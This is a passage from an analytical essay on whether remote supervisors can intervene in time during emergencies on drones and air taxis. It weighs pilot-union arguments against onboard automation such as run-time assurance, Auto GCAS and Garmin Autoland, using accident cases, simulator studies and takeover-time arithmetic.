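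The thrust readings would have shown a supervisor watching this flight that it had lost both engines, even if they couldn't hear the birds. But the supervisor would still have had to notice the alert, drop whatever they were doing, and begin choosing between two airports and a river while the aircraft lost altitude.

Sullenberger needed only seconds to switch on the ignition and the auxiliary power unit, and software could be written to do the same. But he took a minute or two to choose the river. The case is therefore strong evidence that something on board has to act at once, and weaker evidence that a person on the ground could not help decide where to land.

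Boeing expects air taxis to fly mostly between 1,200 and 4,000 feet, and Flight 1549 lost its engines in the middle of that range.

### Evidence from a different job

Much of the unions' evidence concerns removing one of an airliner's two pilots. The best evidence is a 2017 study in which NASA and the FAA put 36 pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. They flew seven scenarios with a full crew, with one pilot resting, and alone. Six of the scenarios involved a problem. Pilots flying alone managed the emergencies but flew less accurately, and they rated the workload and safety as unacceptable.

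This is good evidence for keeping the second pilot in a 737. But Boeing designed that cockpit for two people, and the remaining pilot still had to fly the aircraft. A supervisor of automated drones has a different job and can fail in different ways.

The same problem affects the figures on pilots who collapse in flight. ALPA cites an FAA circular that counts 32 cases in small commercial aircraft, which led to 32 deaths that accident investigators attributed to having only one pilot. In airliners over the same period, the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally in all 51 cases. The lone pilots had no one on the ground who could take over, so the comparison shows the danger of having no backup but doesn't measure how well a remote backup would work.

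ALPA said in a 2024 paper that progress with air taxis should not count in favour of smaller airline crews, because the operating conditions and safety standards differ. The same differences call for caution in applying evidence from airlines to air taxis.

Supporters of smaller crews point out that airline crews have shrunk before. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from the British aerospace research body ATI, describes half a century of "de-crewing". ALPA replies that going from three pilots to two reduced the redundancy in the cockpit, while going from two to one eliminates it. This reply is fair for an airliner that only the remaining pilot can fly. With capable software on board, redundancy depends instead on whether the software and the supervisor can back each other up.

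The academic review *Single-pilot airline operations* is more optimistic than the unions. It suggests that engineers may solve the technological and safety problems, and that airlines' operational challenges may decide whether the idea works.

### Rescues and the accidents beside them

The unions illustrate their case with emergencies that crews survived. These examples cannot show how often a crew helps, because they leave out the flights on which a crew made things worse.

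Even some of the rescues are mixed evidence for keeping a crew on board. In 2001 an Air Transat airliner ran out of fuel over the Atlantic, and its pilots glided it to a safe landing in the Azores. ALPA says a single pilot could not have managed this. But ALPA also reports that the aircraft had been leaking fuel for more than an hour before the engines stopped, and that the crew did not at first see the odd readings as an emergency. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people, also happened with two pilots on board. ALPA rightly cites them as a warning about automation, but they also show that a crew in the cockpit may fail to diagnose what the aircraft's software is doing.

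ALPA replies that accident statistics are biased against pilots, because they record the mistakes pilots make in crashes but not the accidents pilots prevent. In a 2024 paper, it says that crews deal with malfunctions on 20% of normal flights and that 99.9994% of malfunctions do not lead to an accident. It also quotes William Kaliardos of the FAA, who argues that automating a task only moves human error, often to a place where the consequences are worse.

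The reply is right about the missing data, but those percentages cannot replace it. They count every malfunction that ended harmlessly as a crew success, including any that would have ended harmlessly without the crew. ALPA says most led to nothing more than a maintenance report. The figures also do not separate faults that a pilot had to correct within ten seconds from faults that could have waited until landing, which a remote supervisor could plausibly handle.

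Pilot unions and aircraft manufacturers both have money at stake. Smaller crews would leave unions with fewer members and help manufacturers sell aircraft. ECA says commercial pressure contributed to bad decisions about the 737 MAX and wants independent regulators to scrutinise plans for smaller crews.

The unions' interest goes beyond protecting cockpit jobs. IFALPA's *Remote Pilots* (2019), from the international federation of pilots' unions, considers how to represent pilots who work from the ground. Remote piloting could bring the unions new members if each aircraft still had its own pilot. The federation and ECA also object to having one air traffic controller run several airports at once, even though pilots do not do that job. IFALPA's *Remote Towers* (2025) cites unresolved concerns about human performance and communication.

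ALPA sometimes claims more than its evidence supports. Ambrosi (2024), in *Testimony of Captain Jason Ambrosi*, told the Senate that "no technological or procedural pathway today or in the future" could make up for removing an airline pilot. Experiments with current cockpits and software cannot establish that this will never be possible.

### When nobody is on board

The argument about wordless coordination mostly does not apply to delivery drones or uncrewed freighters, because they have no pilot on board to coordinate with. Supervisors still have to coordinate with each other during a handoff, but they can sit in the same room. Lost manual skill matters only if the emergency plan requires someone to fly the aircraft by hand.

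The missing cues and the time needed to catch up remain problems. Shively and colleagues identified both while assuming that each pilot had only one aircraft, so giving every drone its own supervisor would not remove them. Adding more aircraft makes catching up harder. The consequences are different when no one is on board, however, and the same researchers note that this may justify a different approach to managing risk. That reasoning would not apply to air taxis, which would carry passengers but have no pilot on board to notice a strange vibration.

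When the FAA proposed its rule for drones flying beyond the operator's sight, pilots' groups focused on dangers other than late intervention. Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* that they objected to giving drones right of way over crewed aircraft in some airspace, to weak detect-and-avoid requirements, and to looser training and oversight for operators. TTD, a federation of US transport unions, also opposed the lower standards for aircraft and pilots. Better detect-and-avoid equipment would protect a helicopter crew most reliably if the drone could turn away without waiting for its supervisor, so in this respect the unions' demand for safer drones supports more automation on board.

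## The case that the aircraft must handle the first moments itself

Supporters of this third view agree with the pilots' unions that a person on the ground often cannot act in time in the seconds after a failure, but they do not conclude that every aircraft needs its own pilot. They think an aircraft's safety should not depend on the person on the ground, so they want software on board to bring the aircraft to a safe state without help, for example by landing, circling or turning away from traffic. The supervisor would then make the decisions that can wait a few minutes.

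This argument works if the software does better in the first seconds than a supervisor who is still looking for the right aircraft on a screen, even if the software doesn't fly better than a good pilot.

### Who acts as time runs out

*A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy* (Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, 2022) considers two remotely piloted aircraft on course to collide, beginning with one pilot per aircraft. While the aircraft are far apart, an air traffic controller has time to find a solution and pass it on. As they get closer, going through the controller would take too long, so the remote pilot has to lead. In the last stage, the pilot no longer has time to react, so the aircraft has to avoid the collision by itself.

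When each pilot supervises several aircraft, software does more of the work. A busy pilot may respond to a controller too slowly even when the conflict is far off, so the pilot leads from the start, with help from software. At closer range, software in the ground station leads, and in the final stage the aircraft still acts alone.

If the link fails, nobody on the ground can command the aircraft, so it has to avoid traffic on its own, however much time there is. Even a company with one ground pilot per aircraft would therefore need onboard software that can do this. Once the aircraft has that software, there is little reason to make it wait for permission in the last few seconds before a possible collision, even when the link is working.

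Sakakeeny and colleagues do not say how many seconds each stage lasts or at what point relying on the pilot stops being safe.

### What is left for the supervisor

Wing's delivery drones already work roughly this way. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, run by Oregon State University with the company, that shows what is left for the supervisor to do. In simulated one-hour sessions, Wing's supervisors had to spot crewed aircraft on a traffic display, follow them for several minutes and decide whether to respond. Then, about 52 minutes in, they received a report of high winds or low cloud, and the researchers expected them to pause deliveries.

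Supervisors can also have information that no single aircraft has. If one drone's battery fails in an odd way, every drone with a battery from the same batch may be at risk, and someone has to decide whether to ground them all. When a drone has lost its link, the supervisor can still warn air traffic control and other pilots by other means, and controllers can move the traffic they control out of its way. The supervisor also still chooses where to divert an aircraft whose landing site has closed, as in Wisk's plan.

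### From a fault to a safe landing

Onboard contingency automation first has to detect that something is wrong. Software compares each reading with what it should be, so a motor that turns more slowly than commanded counts as a fault. Sensors can fail too. Most aircraft carry three or four copies of critical equipment, so that the good copies can outvote a bad one, according to Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. (This is Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory, not the Hobbs who wrote *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*.)

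The software then has to choose a response, and the possible responses can conflict. A drone with a nearly empty battery should land at once, but there may be people below. A drone may also have to cross its geofence to avoid a helicopter on a converging path. Designers therefore rank the responses in advance.

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) uses several monitors, each for a different danger. A component called the Moral Compass gives control to the task with the highest priority at that moment. According to NASA slides, its rules cover when safety should come before the mission and when human life should come before the aircraft.

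Each monitor prevents harm in its own way. A geofence monitor projects the aircraft's path and turns the aircraft back before it reaches the boundary. Traffic-avoidance software predicts where both aircraft will be and manoeuvres if they would pass too close. A forced-landing program, much like the one in NASA's research station, diverts the aircraft to an emergency site. NASA says one aim of EVAA is to help show what an aircraft with no pilot on board would need to fly without any link.

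In simulators, EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards then under consideration for small drones. NASA also says EVAA's forced landings were no less safe than those of a human pilot with the aircraft in sight, at least in rural and wilderness areas. Cities have far fewer empty fields, so we can infer little about air taxis from the landing results. The pandemic kept the team from completing its flight tests.

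### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

The software that flies an automated aircraft may be too complex for anyone to prove safe, especially if it includes a neural network. Engineers can work around this by adding a much simpler program that monitors for danger and takes over when necessary, an approach called run-time assurance. Mark Skoog, who led NASA's work on EVAA, describes it in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* as monitoring a safety boundary.

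The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a complex controller for best performance and a second controller, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

The monitor has to take over while an escape is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A monitor therefore needs to check whether an escape would still work, as well as whether the aircraft is safe now.

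An onboard monitor can decide when to take control by repeatedly simulating an escape manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position. The simulated aircraft has to stay clear of every hazard on the way and finish somewhere it can safely remain. A drone that can hover might stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft might circle. When the escape is about to become impossible, the monitor takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

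A drone descending at speed v that can slow down at a rate a needs a height of v²/2a to stop, plus vt if t seconds pass before it starts to slow down. At 10 metres a second, slowing by 5 metres a second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop. An onboard monitor that reacts in a tenth of a second adds 1 metre. A supervisor who takes ten seconds adds 100 metres, bringing the total to 110 metres, which is most of the 400 feet (122 metres) below which delivery drones fly.

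The monitor relies on a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the monitor's safety guarantees are invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from that model. For example, if a failing motor halves the drone's ability to slow down, then by the same formula it needs 20 metres to stop, and a monitor that still assumes 10 metres will act too late.

### The minimum for several drones

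*Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)* (Ljungren and McLaughlin, 2024) lists the minimum automation needed to supervise several small drones beyond the operator's sight. The list came from an FAA-funded project led by the company Anzen Unmanned. The project team listed every task that needed the operator's attention, then looked for ways to automate each one. Each drone must fly preplanned routes, including take-off and both normal and emergency landings, send reliable safety data to the ground, and respond to certain events without waiting for a command.

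| Event | What the drone does by itself |
|---|---|
| It nears the side or top of its operating area | Stays inside an onboard geofence |
| It nears a crowd, a tall obstacle, critical infrastructure or an area without a link | Stays out of a marked exclusion zone |
| The command-and-control link develops a fault | Returns to a preset safe landing zone |
| Another aircraft broadcasts its position nearby | Makes a predictable avoidance manoeuvre |
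| Satellite navigation develops a fault | Lands, using another source for its altitude |
| The battery is low | Returns to a preset safe landing zone |
| The battery is critically low | Makes a controlled landing |

The drones in this project typically avoided traffic by descending to about 50 feet above the ground, where crewed aircraft seldom fly. In an emergency landing, a drone had to slow down before it came within 10 feet of the ground, to reduce the risk of seriously injuring anyone underneath.

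The list does not cover every danger. It has no separate entry for a failed motor, and it requires the drone to detect only aircraft that broadcast their position, although a ground sensor can detect others where the operation needs one. Ljungren and McLaughlin recommend further automation for operators who want more drones per person, including onboard detection of people on the ground and of aircraft that do not broadcast.

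Their operators also still have an emergency role. The project used the third level on a scale from zero to five, at which the software flies the drone but a person must always be ready to take control. Its stated reason is that small drones typically lack the proven reliability that more complex operations need. The minimum list therefore supports much of the third view, but these drones do not yet meet that view's main requirement, that safety should not depend on the person.

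### The F-16 that recovered by itself

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, a system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues cite this as an example of run-time assurance.

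The instructor saw the emergency begin and knew at once what the aircraft needed to do, but he could only talk to the student. Someone with a working command link might have succeeded, but even a person already watching the right aircraft would have had only seconds to act.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) combines the aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map to predict whether a crash is imminent. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

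Hobbs and Li report that the designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions came last even though it was the system's purpose. A pilot in one study explained that a single mistake by the system would probably make pilots turn it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until after a pilot would normally have pulled up.

The system has saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014, according to the latest count, which appears in both Lockheed Martin's account and Hobbs and Li. Air Combat Command reports that in testing it performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. That is a strong record, but with 95% confidence it rules out only a failure rate worse than about one in 560 recoveries.

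These saves are more convincing than the unions' examples of crews rescuing a flight, because Auto GCAS waits so long to intervene that most of these aircraft would very probably have crashed without it.

However, the system only stops pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, a type of crash that Lockheed Martin says accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of these. Such a system would not have helped Flight 1549, which had no thrust to climb with.

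### An emergency landing in Colorado

Garmin's Autoland can take over a small aircraft and land it without a pilot's help. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it starts automatically if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself on the radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

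Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged and steered the aircraft toward Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport.

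Both pilots were conscious and could have switched the system off, but chose to leave it on. The aircraft's operator said they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator also mentioned the system's "all-or-nothing" design. The pilots monitored the system, ready to take over if it malfunctioned, and it landed the aircraft safely. They were in effect supervising it, but unlike people on the ground, they could feel what the aircraft was doing and take the controls at once.

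Autoland flew well but wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. It also announced a landing in 19 minutes. A pilot wearing an oxygen mask made a couple of calls on the emergency frequency, but the tower controller thought the aircraft had no working radio. A supervisor on the ground could have used those 19 minutes to find out what had happened and tell the tower.

King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes Garmin as saying that the King Air landing was Autoland's first start-to-finish use in an actual emergency. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that it was still the only recorded emergency use by October 2026, when more than 2,500 aircraft had the system. One success is not enough to estimate how often the system would work. The King Air also had plenty of height, so the landing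 did not test a failure close to the ground.

### Failures nobody planned for

The main objection to this view is that designers can prepare responses only to failures they have thought of. William Kaliardos of the FAA told the 2018 workshop recorded by the National Academies that full automation was probably not feasible in the foreseeable future, because people lacked the experience to automate responses to unknown circumstances. At the same workshop, Rob Hughes of Northrop Grumman, a pilot, questioned the assumption that more autonomy means more safety and asked how well automation would withstand deliberate disruption.

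Nadine Sarter, a University of Michigan researcher, thought existing systems worked because people adapted to them. In the National Academies' *Transition Planning from Old to New Ground-Control Systems* (2018), she warned that operations with one person per aircraft may already push that adaptability to its limit. Software has improved a great deal since 2018, but nobody can test a response to a failure they have not anticipated.

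Automation can also respond to a faulty sensor reading as if the emergency were real. In both 737 MAX accidents, false readings from a single sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly. Voting between several sensors helps, but Hobbs and Li warn that duplicating an AI system may not. Copies with the same flaw can all make the same error at once.

An unnecessary response can do more harm than the emergency it was meant to prevent. Suppose a type of drone has one emergency every 10,000 flight hours, and that each would end in a crash without automation. An automatic landing prevents 90% of those crashes, but sensor faults also trigger ten unnecessary landings over the same period. Ten of every eleven automatic landings would be unnecessary. The system would still prevent more accidents than it caused as long as fewer than 9% of the unnecessary landings caused an accident. Landing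 on a known pad could easily stay below that rate, but releasing a parachute over a busy road might not.

Supporters of onboard automation can reply that a rushed remote operator also fails when something new goes wrong. The operator usually relies on the aircraft's own sensors, so a false altitude reading also appears on the operator's screen. The operator might notice that the reading makes no sense, but that takes time. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 never recognised their stall, even though they were on board and had several minutes.

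This reply is persuasive for failures close to the ground, where a supervisor may not have time to understand a strange problem. It is weaker when the aircraft is high up, because the supervisor then has time to compare readings, ask colleagues and try something that is not on the list. Where possible, the first automatic response should therefore give the supervisor a chance to correct a mistake, for example by circling at a safe height instead of landing immediately.

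### Whether to keep manual control

If the aircraft handles emergencies by itself, a supervisor may not need manual controls. Wing and Wisk have both chosen to leave them out. Supporters of this design can point to the delay in the link between supervisor and aircraft, and to Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they seldom use. A supervisor who can take over by hand might also interrupt an automatic response that was working.

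The FAA has proposed rules that would have supervisors give drones high-level commands through simplified controls. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the agency's reasoning that the industry relies on "technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight". DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that many operators object that the proposal would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots.

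Emergency services have a different reason for wanting manual control. Jason Day, who covers public safety for the outlet Autonomy Global, writes that the proposal seems designed for preplanned, automated missions, while public safety crews direct their drones as events unfold. A police pilot searching for a missing person may want to look behind a particular building, which no planner could have included in the route. That pilot is probably flying just one drone and watching it closely, so keeping manual control has few drawbacks, whereas a supervisor of 20 delivery drones would have to neglect 19 of them to fly one by hand.

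Some of this disagreement comes from treating manual control as all or nothing. A supervisor needs practice, a fast link and usually a live picture to steer a drone by hand near the ground, but may need only one command to cancel a mistaken landing or choose a different site. The supervisor could keep those options without a joystick, but only if the station shows what the aircraft is about to do and how much time is left to change it. Autoland's pilots, by contrast, could only leave the whole system on or take back the whole flight.

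Sakakeeny and colleagues ask whether the remote pilot should remain responsible for an aircraft that has the authority to act alone. Even a limited override raises this question. An override that the supervisor has no realistic chance of using in time does little for safety, and the supervisor may be blamed for an accident they could not have prevented.

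## How much time an emergency leaves and how long a takeover takes

Unions, manufacturers and supporters of onboard automation disagree first about time. A remote supervisor can prevent an accident only if taking over takes less time than the emergency leaves. Researchers have measured parts of the takeover time, and simple arithmetic gives a reasonable estimate of the time available.

### Adding up a takeover

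Takeover time has seven parts:

takeover time = detection + alert + switching + understanding + decision + command + response

These steps are the same as in the earlier example of the drone with a failing motor. Switching means turning to the right aircraft, understanding means rebuilding situation awareness for that flight, and response is the time the aircraft takes to start reacting.

Some parts of a takeover can overlap, since a supervisor may start thinking about a response while still selecting the aircraft, but each part usually has to wait for the one before it. Saving half a second on the link makes little difference if the supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand the problem.

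The available time is shorter than the time to impact, because the remedy takes time too:

available time = time to impact − time the remedy needs

A parachute, for example, needs time to open.

### Time to the ground and time to act

Suppose a delivery drone loses all lift at 400 feet. Ignoring air resistance, it reaches the ground in 5 seconds, using the formula √(2h/g), where h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 32 feet per second squared. If the parachute needs the last 100 feet to open and slow the drone, the release command must take effect within 4.3 seconds.

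Air resistance adds a little time. If it limits the drone's fall to 45 miles an hour, the fall takes about 7.5 seconds and the parachute deadline moves to about 6 seconds. But most deliveries include some flying below 400 feet, and from 200 feet the deadline is 2.5 seconds without air resistance.

After an engine failure, the time left to act depends partly on where the aircraft can land. A light aircraft gliding from 500 feet and sinking at 800 feet a minute reaches the ground in about 38 seconds. If there is a good field straight ahead, the pilot or supervisor can use much of that time to prepare. If the only field is at right angles to the flight path, a normal turn of three degrees a second takes 30 seconds, so it has to begin within about 8 seconds. In practice it has to begin sooner, because an aircraft sinks faster while turning and needs a moment to level its wings.

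Flight 1549 had much longer, about 212 seconds, based on the times in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report for the bird strike (15:27:11) and touchdown (15:30:43). Sullenberger gives 208 seconds. The crew lost the chance to get back to an airport well before touchdown.

### Could Flight 1549 have returned to an airport?

In April 2009, an NTSB team that included members from Airbus, US Airways, a pilots' union and the French accident investigation bureau tested this in Toulouse, France. Pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator set to match the accident flight's weight, wind, speed and position. The attempts to reach an airport began shortly before the engines lost thrust. Investigators discarded 5 of the 20 attempts because of poor data or simulator faults.

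When the pilots turned towards an airport immediately, they landed successfully in 8 of the 15 valid attempts. They succeeded in 5 of 7 attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13, 2 of 6 at its runway 22, and 1 of 2 at Teterboro in New Jersey.

The investigators had fully briefed these pilots on what would happen, which gave them a big advantage over Sullenberger and Skiles. A real crew has to recognise how much thrust it has lost and then decide what to do. To allow for this, the investigators had a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back towards runway 13. They tried this only once, and the pilot did not reach the runway.

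A single failed attempt is weak evidence, because it could easily happen even if half of all delayed attempts succeeded. But the aircraft's gliding performance supports the same conclusion. According to the airline's checklist, an A320 without engines sinks at about 1,600 feet a minute and glides about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. In 35 seconds it therefore loses about 930 feet, or 2.3 miles of range, and Flight 1549 was heading away from LaGuardia at the time. The pilots probably had less than 35 seconds to start turning back after the bird strike, which happened about three minutes before the aircraft reached the water.

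An emergency can have a different deadline for each option. In this one, the chance to reach a runway ended much earlier than the chance to land on the river. Sullenberger did not commit to the river until about 137 seconds after the bird strike. He told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he had then fallen short he would have had nowhere else to land.

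Understanding the failure also took time, even in the cockpit. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because he did not know how badly the birds had damaged them. When he shut off the left engine to restart it, its gauge still showed the core turning at about 83%, although the engine was producing almost no useful thrust. A supervisor on the ground who saw the same number could easily have made the same mistake.

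The aircraft would have needed constant control even if there had been more time to choose a landing place. In the last 200 feet, Sullenberger was so busy that his speed fell 15 to 19 knots below the lowest recommended speed. Ground-proximity alarms had suppressed the low-speed warning. From about 150 feet down to the water, the aircraft's software limited how far the nose could rise, which helped to prevent a stall. If a supervisor on the ground had chosen the river, something on board would still have had to do this flying.

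### How fast remote pilots answer traffic alerts

The best measurements of remote pilots come from a NASA simulation of aircraft on conflicting paths. Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, analysed data from 15 drone pilots whose experience was mostly military. Each pilot flew three 40-minute sessions, with one, three or five simulated Reapers (large military drones) at 5,000 to 12,000 feet. The pilots also sent the aircraft to survey sites, searched camera footage for targets and talked to air traffic control.

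In each session, six other aircraft came into conflict with the pilot's own. A yellow alert appeared when the two aircraft were about 55 seconds from coming too close, and the pilot was supposed to talk to air traffic control before turning. A red alert meant that about 25 seconds remained and the pilot should turn at once. "Too close" meant roughly within two-thirds of a nautical mile horizontally and 450 feet vertically, so a pilot who missed the deadline would not necessarily collide with the other aircraft.

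The researchers timed the pilots from the alert until they sent the first avoiding command. The table also includes the pilots' average time to first reaction when there was only one conflict. That average comes from *Multi-UAS HITL*, slides by Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) on the same experiment.

| Average seconds after the alert | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reaction, one conflict | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
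| First command, red alert | 8.6 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| First command, yellow alert | 15.7 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| First command for the other aircraft, when two had conflicts at once | – | 30.5 | 28.1 |

Supervising more aircraft added little delay when only one of them had a conflict. If that aircraft was not on the pilot's main display, switching to it added about two to three seconds. The delay was much longer when two aircraft had conflicts at the same time. Pilots usually dealt with the one they were already looking at, and some did not notice the other until its alert turned red.

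These results support the companies' case more than the unions'. Pilots kept the required distance in about 99% of the 265 conflicts, and a slow response caused only one of the three failures. In the other two, the pilot had avoided the traffic but returned to the original route too soon. Response times with five aircraft per pilot were close to those in an earlier NASA experiment with one aircraft per pilot, where pilots averaged 10 seconds for red alerts and 18 for yellow.

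But the software detected the other aircraft, sounded the alarm and marked the headings and altitudes that would lead to trouble, so the pilot mainly had to choose an unmarked one. The pilots had also just practised the task and knew more conflicts were coming. A supervisor who sees an unfamiliar engine reading after weeks without a problem may take much longer. Supervisors at companies like Wing may have more attention to spare, though, because they do not have to direct each aircraft from place to place by hand.

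The researchers also left the slowest pilot out of the averages, because this pilot responded much more slowly and came too close much more often than everyone else. That makes sense for estimating typical performance, and a company could try to screen out such pilots during training. But a company can't base its safety case on typical pilots, because accidents are likely to come from the slowest responses. The remaining pilots responded late in one of 265 conflicts, which is consistent, with 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 56.

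The pilots did far worse at tasks that had no alarm. They had to keep each aircraft circling a site for four or five minutes and then move it on. They overran by an average of 16 seconds with one aircraft and 214 seconds with five. Nobody was in danger, so they had good reason to put this task last. Still, a supervisor can take this long to act without an alert, and some emergencies begin with a failure that the software does not recognise.

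Pilots also took longer to answer messages about the status of the aircraft when they supervised more of them. Among the ten pilots whose replies the researchers had, the average was 44 seconds with one aircraft, 69 with three and 81 with five. A colleague or controller who needs information from a busy supervisor may therefore wait over a minute for it. These figures do not measure how long the pilots needed to understand a flight, because they had more urgent things to do than answer messages.

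The measured times cover only the middle of the takeover, from the alert until the pilot sends the command. If detection and the alert take one second, the link takes one and the aircraft takes two to start turning, the full takeover for a red alert would take about 13 seconds with one aircraft and 15 with five. For the other aircraft in a double conflict, it would take 32 to 34 seconds. These totals assume the link is working normally.

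### Joining a flight that someone else is flying

Supervisors may be able to catch up on an unfamiliar flight better than the unions expect. NASA has studied ground operators who monitor many single-pilot airliners and give one their full attention when its pilot asks for help. *Pilot Situation Awareness and Its Implications for Single Pilot Operations* describes an experiment with 35 commercial pilots. The researchers compared operators who could follow a flight to some extent before the call for help with operators who could not.

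Walter Johnson of NASA writes in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* that ground operators who had not followed a flight could still "jump in and provide assistance", at least when the ground station showed the weather and other surroundings as well as the state of the aircraft's systems. He reports no evidence that not having followed the flight affected their workload or situation awareness once they were helping.

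This challenges ECA's claim that a ground pilot would lose life-saving time catching up. It also suggests that spending money on a display that helps supervisors quickly understand an unfamiliar flight may do more good than asking them to watch every flight closely all day. A company could then bring in a relief supervisor who had not been watching the aircraft.

The result is about how well the operators understood the flight once they were helping, not how long they took to understand it. They also had a pilot on board who could fly the aircraft and explain the problem while they caught up. In an air taxi with nobody at the controls, software would have to do both.

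ALPA has cited another NASA experiment in which ground pilots confused the states of different flights after something went wrong. Both findings can be true, because an operator may learn the state of one flight quickly from a good display but still struggle to keep several apart, especially if they have to return to the others before the first problem is over.

### Replacing a pilot who has collapsed

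The European research project SAFELAND studied a harder case, in which an airliner's only pilot collapses and someone on the ground has to take over. In *Evaluation of operating procedures for single pilot incapacitation*, Martins, Lieb and colleagues tested the takeover procedure with five Swiss airline pilots, acting as ground operators, and five Swedish air traffic controllers.

Each pilot took part in two simulated flights. In one, the airliner was at about 12,000 feet and close to Düsseldorf when its pilot collapsed, and the ground operator was already assisting only that flight. In the other, the airliner was at about 33,000 feet and entering Hungarian airspace. Its ground operator was also supporting four other flights, so they took control briefly and then handed the airliner over to a stand-by operator, who had started studying the flight when the alert came in.

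The operator first had to call the aircraft and confirm that the pilot had collapsed, then take control, check the aircraft's state, declare an emergency and tell the controller that the aircraft was now under ground command. On the Hungarian flight, the operator also had to announce the handoff, brief the stand-by operator on the aircraft's position, altitude and heading, and acknowledge the transfer. The stand-by operator then consulted the airline about where to land and sent the aircraft a new flight plan.

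Martins and colleagues assessed the procedure through observation, questionnaires and interviews, and reported no takeover times. If each of the eight steps up to the end of the handoff took, say, 15 seconds, the handoff would be complete after two minutes. An airliner cruising on autopilot at 450 knots would fly 15 nautical miles in that time, which is usually harmless. But on final approach, where an airliner typically descends at around 700 feet a minute, it would descend 350 feet during the first two steps alone.

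The pilots and controllers liked the procedures, especially the communication between the people involved. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's summary on the European Union's research website, concludes that SAFELAND "could be a robust proposal" for dealing with a collapsed pilot. The pilots were less happy with the ground station. Four of the five disliked having no manual control, and three wanted a second person on the ground to help. Some also wanted a camera in the cockpit, which could help an operator confirm more quickly that the pilot had collapsed.

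The researchers made the generous assumption that the data link was reliable, the weather was good and nothing else failed. The aircraft had one system that detected the pilot's collapse and another that could land the plane. The operator mainly had to choose a destination and coordinate with other people, while the software handled the part of the flight with the least time to spare. Martins and colleagues say that future tests should include harder cases, such as breaking off a landing at a late stage.

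The project's staffing plan also accounts for the shortage of time near the ground. One operator would support several airliners during the cruise, but each airliner would have its own operator during departure and arrival. Under this plan, an airline could still save money on long flights, but an air taxi company would save much less because its aircraft spend so much of each trip taking off or landing.

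### Whether better displays save time

Designers are trying to make supervisors aware of trouble sooner. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. The position of the vibration shows where another vehicle is coming from and, for drones, whether the danger is above or below.

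Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone using the screens alone, the vest alone with the screens off, or both. They rated their own situation awareness higher with the vest, and their workload did not change significantly. In the drone scenario, the average awareness rating was 16.0 with the screens alone, and 21.5 both with the vest alone and with the two together.

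Wang and colleagues note that an earlier comparison found people's ratings of their own awareness to be more closely related to their confidence than to what they knew. Their own experiment did not test whether the vest helps people act in time, because participants only described the danger, with no time limit, and never controlled the vehicle. The researchers recorded when each person pressed a button to say they were ready to answer, but did not report those times.

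The vest might save little time in this scenario. Up to three other drones approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres a second, so they would have arrived in a little over three seconds. The vest gave a one-second vibration for each drone, one after another, so with three approaching it would have finished its warning just before the collision. The drone needs to move by itself when a danger is this close. An earlier alert could still be useful, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which vibrating seats helped drivers take over from automated cars more quickly.

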